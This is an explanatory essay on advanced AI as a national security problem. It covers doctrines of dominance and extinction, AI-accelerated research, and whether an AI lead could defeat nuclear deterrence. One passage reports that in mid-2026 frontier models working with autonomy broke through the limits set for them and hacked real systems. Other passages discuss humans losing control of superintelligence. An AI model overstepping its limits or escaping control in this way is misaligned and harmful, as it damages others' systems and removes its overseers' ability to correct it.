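# Advanced AI as a national security problem: the arguments and the restrictions that follow from them

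## What it means to call AI a matter of national survival

Many officials, researchers and company leaders argue that the country that controls the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could dominate all others, and that a country that falls behind could lose its independence. The argument centres on the United States and China, which lead AI development. Governments have acted on it by limiting who may buy advanced chips, use certain AI models, invest in AI companies or learn how the technology works.

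Much of the argument concerns systems more capable than any now in public use. Researchers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, and "superintelligence" for AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. "Transformative AI" is a looser term for any AI that changes economies and power as much as the industrial revolution did.

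On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the legal definition stayed the same, but that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new one. A federal document about "super intelligence" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot.

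### Three separate claims

Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The slogan doesn't specify what the winner gets, and it could mean at least three different things.

One claim is that AI is useful to armed forces, which hardly anyone disputes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that the US Department of War and other security agencies were using its Claude models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations (Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). But military usefulness alone does not make a lead in a technology a matter of national survival, since armies also depend on trucks and radios, and a lead in those is not described that way.

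A stronger claim is that a lead in AI shifts the balance of power by giving the leading state an advantage over its rivals in arms, intelligence or wealth. Trump's November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, places America "in a race for global technology dominance" (text in Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025). A later order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the milder claim that advanced AI strengthens the nation and raises new security considerations. Such claims concern how much power a state has relative to others. Most states are far weaker than the United States and have stayed independent. A state that falls behind loses influence, bargaining power and perhaps allies, but it can still govern itself.

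The stronger claim, about survival, is that control of the most advanced AI decides whether a state stays independent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". In international relations, anarchy means only that no authority stands above states. Under hierarchy, one state would give orders and the rest would obey. The leading state would supposedly achieve this through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers.

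Evidence that AI helps an army sort satellite images does little to support the claim that AI is a matter of national survival. For that claim to hold, AI must become much more capable, and the leading country must stay ahead, turn its lead into usable force before others copy, steal or counter it, and keep control of its own systems. Rendall and colleagues, who warn against racing, report serious doubts about these assumptions. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and other sceptics expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

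### Two meanings of "existential", and what a state can lose

People with opposing views on AI policy call the technology "existential" in two different senses. When Amodei wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries, he meant a danger to states and their systems of government. In writing on AI safety, an existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Amodei has endorsed this second idea too. He was one of the company heads who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

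A state can end without its people dying, as Czechoslovakia did when it split by agreement into two new states at the end of 1992, but human extinction would end every state at once. A policy that lowers one of these dangers can raise the other, so calling AI "existential" does not show whether the speaker wants to speed up its development or stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four paths for AI development by the risks each carries. One is a US national project to build advanced AI first and take unilateral control of its development worldwide. The paper rates the risk of misuse by rogue actors as low on that path, but the risks of war between great powers, of humans losing control of AI and of a lasting bad regime as high. These are judgements by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international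 halt, and someone more hopeful about controlling AI would rate the paths differently.

A state's survival can mean keeping its territory, its self-government or its political system, and it can lose one without losing the others. It loses territory through annexation. It can also keep its borders but lose self-government. Hungary during the Cold War had a flag and a seat at the United Nations, but Soviet troops crushed its attempt to choose its own course in 1956. Japan lost its political system after 1945, when American occupiers drafted its new constitution. A political system can also fall from within. Amodei gave this as a reason for refusing to let the US government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values.

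Scholars disagree about how much weight survival deserves. Realist scholars of international relations assume that states put it before every other goal, because nobody else will protect them. Critics answer that governments trade it against other goals, as the Czechs and Slovaks did when they dissolved Czechoslovakia. The disagreement matters in practice because a threat to survival can be used to justify almost any sacrifice. Political scientists use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival and thereby winning acceptance for exceptional measures.

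### What there is to control

A policy to control AI has to specify which AI it covers. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, such as the newest of OpenAI's GPT series. Models drop out of this category as better ones appear, so a government that wants to regulate frontier models needs a test to identify them. Under a voluntary framework that Trump set up in June 2026, the National Security Agency will use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

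Developers make such models with compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's supply. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, and cannot take them back.

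Keeping a model's weights secret protects only part of its ability, because others can copy some of that ability without the weights through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A company might ask a rival's chatbot a million questions through ordinary paid accounts, then train its own model on the replies.

Two legal terms recur in attempts to stop this. An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreigners. An American firm may need one to ship its best AI chips to a customer in China. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which the law treats as an export even without a shipment. For example, a chip designer in California who shows controlled drawings to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has legally exported them to China.

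A state can control AI by building it, owning it, having access to it or being able to deny it to others. Governments that want to build AI usually speak of AI sovereignty, which *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Canada's government presents domestic computing infrastructure as the only way to stay competitive and independent (*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, 2026). India has a national mission worth about $1.14 billion that combines state-backed compute with models for Indian languages (*Sovereign AI*, 2025).

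*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes ownership of AI, meaning legal title to weights, data and software, from operational control, the practical ability to run AI at scale. Operational control requires electricity, water, land and fibre-optic cable, so a ministry could own an excellent model but lack the electricity to run it for its own army.

Most states have no frontier developer or model of their own, only access to models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "AI middle power" for a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it a say in how companies deploy their models. This influence does not oblige suppliers to keep providing access, and export controls are the main legal tool for denying it.

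A dispute in early 2026 showed that different parties within one country can hold these kinds of control. Anthropic, an American company, built and owned Claude, and the Department of War had access under contract. Anthropic denied Claude to firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, forgoing several hundred million dollars in revenue by Amodei's account. It also refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote that officials responded by threatening to force the removal of these safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The US government could not do everything it wanted with Claude, even though a leading AI developer was American. The claim that "America must control the most advanced AI" therefore doesn't specify whether the government or a company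 should have control, and the two may want different things.

### Three doctrines about where AI leads

What a state should do depends heavily on what AI turns out to be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts published expert statements into three doctrines, named dominance, extinction and replacement. Its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, and they end by calling for international coordination. Their classification is useful even to readers who reject that conclusion.

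Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain power over everyone else. In their view, AI will take over AI research, so each advance will speed up the next and a small lead will widen. The leader will then apply its systems to weapons, cyberattack and industrial production. The resulting advantage will let it make all other countries stop their AI programmes, by threat or by force. The argument depends on the operators being able to control a superintelligence.

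A state strong enough to compete would conclude that it must either be first or stop any rival that would be. A weaker state could only ally itself with a likely winner and hope for restraint, which might leave it in roughly the position of Cold War Hungary. The winner's own institutions would also be at risk. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI system overrides the existing political and military authorities.

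Adherents of the extinction doctrine share these expectations about speed and power but not the confidence about control. They think humanity will lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, and will then die out or permanently lose its say over the future. The estimates of the odds that Amadori and colleagues reproduce run from zero, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95 percent, for Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. If the pessimists are right, winning the race protects no country, and each state has an interest in stopping dangerous development everywhere, including at home. The tools for doing so may be the same as those used in a race for dominance. Barnett and Scher, for instance, want research on how governments could use chip controls to enforce a long moratorium. Someone who supports a chip restriction may therefore have either danger in mind.

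The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over human tasks without overturning the existing order of states and markets. Its more cautious proponents see AI as an ordinary technology that will spread gradually, with scientific obstacles slowing its progress. Others expect machines to do nearly all work. Both groups agree that no single actor will subdue the rest and that humanity will not go extinct. On this view, competition over AI resembles earlier industrial contests, in which a state that falls behind loses growth and influence. The pressing problems are unemployment, concentrated wealth, mass deception and the question of who is responsible for a machine's decisions. A government might still keep chips from a rival's army for ordinary military reasons, but it could not justify this as a matter of national survival.

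Few people fit neatly into one doctrine. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive under all three: on a lasting advantage for democracies, a 10 to 25 percent chance of civilizational catastrophe, and a future in which AI cures most diseases while nations and economies continue. They sorted quotations rather than polling people, so their work cannot show how common each view is. Only the dominance doctrine includes the survival claim. A government that sees, say, a one-in-five chance that this doctrine is right may still act on it, because proof could arrive after the contest is over, and its rivals may reason the same way.

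### AI in late 2026

Governments have some reason to take the possibility seriously. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, which is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. In July and August 2026, several incidents became public in which frontier models, working with some autonomy, broke through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, conclude that these incidents showed AI can hack autonomously from start to finish. Their survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of them current or former US government staff, closed just before the incidents became public. Even so, 63 percent expected AGI-like systems by 2032, with systems resembling superintelligence about five years later, and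 54 percent thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments, and its small, mostly American sample cannot represent the views of other governments. But the respondents are the kind of people who write threat assessments. They also have reason to worry about a shrinking American lead, since the 2026 Stanford AI Index put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at roughly 3 points, down from 17 in 2023.

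## How a lead in AI is supposed to become military dominance

The most influential statement of the survival claim is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argues that countries with superintelligence will completely dominate countries without it, and compares the situation to the start of the nuclear age. His argument is a chain with five links:

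1. AI takes over AI research, so AI improves faster.
2. A small lead therefore becomes a large one.
3. Superhuman researchers invent new weapons, sensors and cyber tools.
4. The leading country builds these and equips its forces with them before rivals catch up.
5. Those forces can defeat even a country that would retaliate with nuclear weapons.

If each link had an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about one chance in three of holding, which is still high enough to worry a defence ministry.

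A country that turned a lead in AI into military dominance would have a decisive strategic advantage. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, defines this strictly as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. By this test, a country with the world's best drones, hackers and factories would still lack a decisive advantage if Russia could do unacceptable damage to it with nuclear weapons.

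### AI that speeds up AI research

Automated AI research was a forecast when Aschenbrenner wrote, but by late 2026 there was evidence from inside a leading developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

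The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

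Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI must be helping individual researchers by much more than a factor of two if the overall pace of progress has doubled. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, results rise with the square root of labour, so this gain requires roughly four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to a factor of ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve. "Research running ten times faster" can therefore mean that researchers work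 ten times faster, which seems to make progress only about twice as fast, or that progress itself is ten times faster, which nobody has yet observed.

Forecasters took the findings seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Only months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 percent. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.)

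Other evidence from 2026 points to a limit. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The sample was only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and developers have since released stronger models. But the same weaknesses appeared when the team repeated one of the tests with a different company's model.

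These findings are compatible because METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, while the failures came in choosing what to investigate and noticing when an approach was hopeless. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of work. The first link of the chain therefore holds in part. AI is speeding up AI research at one company at least, but people may still have to supply much of the judgement. None of this evidence covers weapons research, in which engineers must also build and test physical things.

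### Whether a small lead grows

Those who expect a small lead to grow think AI could overcome even a shortage of chips or energy, for instance by designing faster chips. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch to investors predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

A lead measured in time differs from a lead measured in ability. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months behind. If progress speeds up, the rival stays six months behind, but the gap in ability grows because each side advances further in six months. For the rival to fall further behind in time as well, the leader must have something the rival cannot get.

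One possible source of a lead is compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has about ten times China's compute and estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years. Another is secret research methods, but they are hard to keep secret. Aschenbrenner thinks that someone could explain the essential recipe for a frontier model in an hour-long call, and that China could start its own rapid cycle of AI research if it stole the weights. Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher. Rivals can also learn a good deal legally, from published papers and from just knowing that something works.

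The measured gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed sharply since 2023, which gives little support to the idea of a runaway lead. It does not refute the idea, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves for a time, and a comparison of public models could miss a lead that had begun to widen in private. The speed-up at Anthropic, for example, shows clearly only when unreleased models are counted.

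### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade. He foresees robot armies, drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, and hacking that could cripple much of an enemy's armed forces. He also expects robots to take over factory work. Economies could then grow by tens of percent a year, and factories could produce billions of drones.

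Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to argue that such a lead decides wars. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but by Aschenbrenner's estimate its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. Two to three years of progress at ten times the normal pace would equal the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years.

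The comparison shows how much a big technological lead helps an army that already has the technology in the field. The coalition had built its weapons long before the war and trained its crews to use them, while a country with 20 years' worth of new designs on its computers would still have to do both. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter the attack. The victory did not give the coalition control of Iraq, where Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The United States had an even clearer technological advantage over its opponents in Vietnam and over the Taliban, but lost both wars.

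### What a six-month lead is worth

Much depends on the time between invention and use. Suppose country A reaches the point where all its research, including weapons research, runs ten times faster than normal, and country B reaches the same point six months later. During its six-month lead, A makes five years' worth of normal progress (10 × 0.5). It then needs three years to test the new weapons, build them in quantity and train its forces, so it is ready 42 months after its research sped up.

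B begins its fast research in month 6 and completes the same five years' worth by month 12, which is 30 months before A can use what it invented. B can spend those months building the same weapons or, probably more cheaply, working out how to counter them. If B also needs three years to equip its forces, its weapons arrive in month 48. A would be the only side with the finished weapons for six months, and B would have known what to expect for two and a half years before A had them.

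Speeding up research further does not help A, because B's research speeds up equally. Let *L* be A's lead, *F* the time needed to equip the forces and *r* the time the research takes. A's weapons are ready at *r* + *F*, and B has the same research at *L* + *r*. A's weapons are ready before B has the research only if *F* is shorter than *L*, whatever the value of *r*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

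| Assumption changed | A's weapons ready | B completes the same research | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 42 | month 12 | B, by 30 months |
| Research runs 20 times faster for both | month 39 | month 9 | B, by 30 months |
| A needs only 3 months to equip its forces | month 9 | month 12 | A, by 3 months |
| A leads by 4 years | month 42 | month 54 | A, by 12 months |
| B's research never speeds up | month 42 | month 60 | A, by 18 months |

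A short lead in AI is most likely to be useful if the leading country can field new military capabilities quickly. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of only months might be enough relies heavily on hacking, because software needs no factory. Robot factories would also speed up production, but they would have to be built first. Even the two-year lead that he calls healthy would be too short if new forces took three years to field. The leading country could also slow its rival's research by guarding its own secrets or sabotaging the rival's programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* and *The Manhattan Trap*, two papers on AI rivalry, discuss the sabotage and war that fear of a rival's dominance may provoke.

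If "ten times faster" describes the researchers rather than the results, the calculation overstates A's progress, since Cotra's figures suggest that six months would produce about one year's worth of progress instead of five. But the calculation also leaves out the research A would do after month 6. A's later designs would stay ahead of B's, and a country able to upgrade its weapons continuously might keep an advantage on the battlefield for as long as the fast progress lasted.

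Pimpale (2026) is more hopeful than most about speeding up production, and argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because so much aerospace work is mental. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. Even if AI did all of this work for free, 31 to 51 percent of the cost would remain, so hardware would be only two to three times cheaper. A tenfold cut also requires large savings in manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects these, since a satellite part that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Lower costs do not necessarily get equipment to an army sooner, however.

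### Can AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A country with far weaker conventional forces can still deter a stronger one if it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would take this capability away, because better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the weaker country's weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

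In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, described three ways to remove a rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker can destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It can disable the systems that would order the retaliation. Or it can build missile defences strong enough to stop whatever survives.

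Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They move through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they occasionally collide underwater. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Pimpale imagines dense networks of radar satellites that spot the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites that detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones that then follow them. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028.

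The defender can respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russian and Chinese submarines also tend to stay near home, where their own navies can protect them and remove foreign sensors. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The tracking was never good enough for a splendid first strike, but the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, which is a reason for defenders not to be complacent.

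Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, trucks that hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath netting and move when they are hard to see. AI is better suited to finding these than to finding submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and foreign engineers can train an AI system on pictures of the launchers China has paraded through Beijing. A system that narrowed the search would also reduce the area an attacker had to bomb.

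Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can cover roads with netting, drive its launchers faster or build trucks that look like launchers. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Pimpale replies that radar satellites could watch the launchers day and night in any weather. But they would still have to distinguish launchers from decoys, and in a crisis the defender could shoot at the satellites.

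**Command systems.** An attacker might try to stop the order to fire nuclear weapons from getting through. In the United States, more than 150 systems help detect an attack and pass on orders. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, and also the hardest to assess. A successful attack might at least delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for submarines and launchers. But nuclear powers use backup networks with different software, and some bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone.

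An attacker also cannot rehearse on the real network, because the rival might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network, and the rival keeps the network's details secret.

**Missile defence.** A defence against a large attack must track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within half an hour. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and predict the warheads' paths. But the attacker can add decoys more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Even a defence that stopped every missile would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo or smuggling it into a port.

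Pimpale thinks cheaper engineering could make missile defence worth its cost. In Pimpale's example, a $10 million interceptor is too expensive a way to stop a $1 million missile, but at $100,000 each, building more interceptors makes sense. That would require the price of interceptors to fall a hundredfold, and Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall. An interceptor would then cost as much as the missile, before counting decoys and interceptors that miss.

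### How certain an attacker would have to be

A first strike must destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, so near-certain success is very hard to achieve. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is about 60 percent. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker would run about a 40 percent risk of a devastating reply. If the rival also has 100 mobile launchers, an attacker with a 99 percent chance against each target would destroy all 110 only about one time in three. At 99.9 percent per target, it would still miss at least one about one time in ten.

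In reality the outcomes would be correlated. A decoy that fools the system once may fool it fifty times, so the attack could succeed completely or fail on a large scale. The attacker would have to estimate these odds without a full test.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academic specialists think that if ten percent of Russia's or China's weapons survived, they would do so much damage that destroying the other 90 percent would hardly matter. US policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Missile defence matters more on this view, since it could intercept a few surviving missiles. Better AI cannot settle how much damage a country would accept, because that is a political question.

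A president would also have to trust the system. Lalwani asks how a president would react today if an AI system reported the position of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Acting on that report would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on information nobody could verify beforehand. Pimpale answers that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing deaths from millions to tens of thousands and making leaders less reluctant to strike. That would weaken the moral restraint but not the fear of retaliation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large lead in AI might make a successful first strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk.

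The main uncertainty is whether AI will improve faster than other states can adapt. If it does, their weapons could be exposed for a time. Covering the oceans with sensors or space with interceptors would be visible and give rivals time to react. But a country using AI to analyse data it already collects might suddenly locate a rival's launchers without the rival noticing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could change their conclusion, though they expect armed forces and governments to lag behind the technology.

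Rivals may react long before any of this works. John Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that the less confident nuclear states are in that ability, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed.

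A leader in AI might also try to get around a rival's nuclear weapons by weakening the rival in many small steps, none serious enough to justify a nuclear reply. Past attempts to coerce nuclear states with economic pressure have had discouraging results. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they still cannot make North Korea give up what it cares about most.

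Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and some others rely on a nuclear-armed ally. To defeat a country with neither, an AI leader would not need a splendid first strike, which destroys an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Superior conventional forces or cyberattacks might be enough. Better AI would make it easier to overpower such a country, but would not by itself give anyone a reason to do so.

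### Slow armies and fast followers

The lead-time calculation assumed that a country needs three years to equip its forces, which many scholars would call optimistic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the use of AI lags decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes endanger lives. Together with Rishi Bommasani, they now describe AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years.

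The parallel with armed forces is close, although Kapoor and colleagues do not discuss them there. An army must test a weapon, write rules for its use, train people and persuade commanders to trust it. Winter-Levy expects such delays to matter most for a nuclear first strike, where an error could be fatal to the attacker's own country.

Those who expect an AI lead to be decisive have two replies. The first is that a superintelligence might also remove the obstacles, for example by simulating tests or operating weapons that need no human crew. Kapoor and colleagues criticize this thinking for ignoring organizations and regulation. Their position does allow for faster procedures, though, and they ask whether simulation could shorten drug trials. The second reply is that armies change quickly when they have to. Ukraine was producing drones by the million within three years of Russia's 2022 invasion.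 That is fast for a military, but the drones were simple weapons, and three years is far longer than a six-month lead.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions how much being first matters. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies, which were not always the countries that invented it or led the most advanced industries. In the late nineteenth century Germany excelled in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead because many ordinary firms adopted new machinery and had engineers trained to use it. On this view, a country with slightly worse AI models but far more people able to use them may end up stronger.

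Astral Codex Ten attributes a similar calculation to China's government. China would accept models one or two years behind America's but put them into robots, drones and missile-targeting systems sooner, while America might keep its better models in data centres answering questions. Ding, however, finds that China is weaker at spreading new technology than at producing it. If that remains true, the United States could lead both in developing AI and in putting it to use.

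Past industrial revolutions took decades, and none of their technologies could do research on its own successor. If AI can do so well enough, the leader might reach superintelligence while the follower was still fitting older models into drones. Astral Codex Ten agrees that China's lead in applications would then look much less impressive. Whether Ding's history applies depends on how well AI can do this research, and the evidence on that is recent and incomplete. If AI progress stays at around twice its former pace, his argument is the better guide, because countries would have time to catch up and adapt.

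### What the winner would do

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks advocates of racing what they would do if their country reached superintelligence a year before its rival. The rival would then know that the technology works and have a strong reason to hurry. The leader could hack the rival's AI programme, bomb its data centres, sell or give it the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth while the rival catches up. Gwern doubts that advocates have chosen one of these options, or that a government would carry it out if they had.

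The obvious precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, which could in principle have preserved the monopoly. Gwern considers this a real plan that was never going to happen. American leaders did not think the public would accept such an attack, and they did not want another war.

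Aschenbrenner argues that once it is clear the United States will win the AI race, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept limits on dangerous technology, and in return the United States would share the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in their affairs. He prefers this to driving them into a last attempt at sabotage.

The offer works only if China believes that it cannot catch up. If it is a year behind and expects to close the gap, or has already stolen the weights, it would do better to negotiate slowly and keep working. Aschenbrenner rejects an earlier treaty between equals because either side could break it and race ahead in secret. A treaty signed after an American victory would carry the same risk unless the United States could inspect its rivals' facilities and was willing to attack those who cheated. Such inspections and the threat of attack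 would make the promise of non-interference worth much less to China.

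## Dangers to a state that need no decisive lead

AI could endanger a state even if no country becomes strong enough to dominate all the others. Jim Mitre, who directs work on emerging risks at the American research organisation RAND, gave the US Senate a list of five dangers in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025): sudden decisive weapons, shifts in national power, non-experts who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability. The list was meant for American senators, and it leaves out a danger that matters more to most other governments, which is that a foreign company or its government could cut off the AI they rely on.

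### Decisive weapons and shifts in power

Mitre's "wonder weapon" can be much narrower than a decisive strategic advantage. His example is AI so good at exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that it destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate by cyberattack. A nuclear power could still retaliate in other ways, but a small country might not recover if it lost its electricity, payments and military communications on the first day of an invasion.

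Nobody has publicly shown such a weapon. AI can find important weaknesses that people have missed. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that it had found some in widely used cryptography, though neither company saw an immediate threat to the public.

Power can also shift more slowly, as armed forces adopt AI at scale. Like Jeffrey Ding, Mitre thinks adoption usually matters more than being first to a breakthrough. He expects AI to affect long-standing military contests, such as those between hiding and finding, or between a few precise weapons and many cheap ones. A small state that relies on hidden missile launchers to resist invasion could lose that protection if a larger neighbour used AI to find them, even if that neighbour had no advantage over the great powers.

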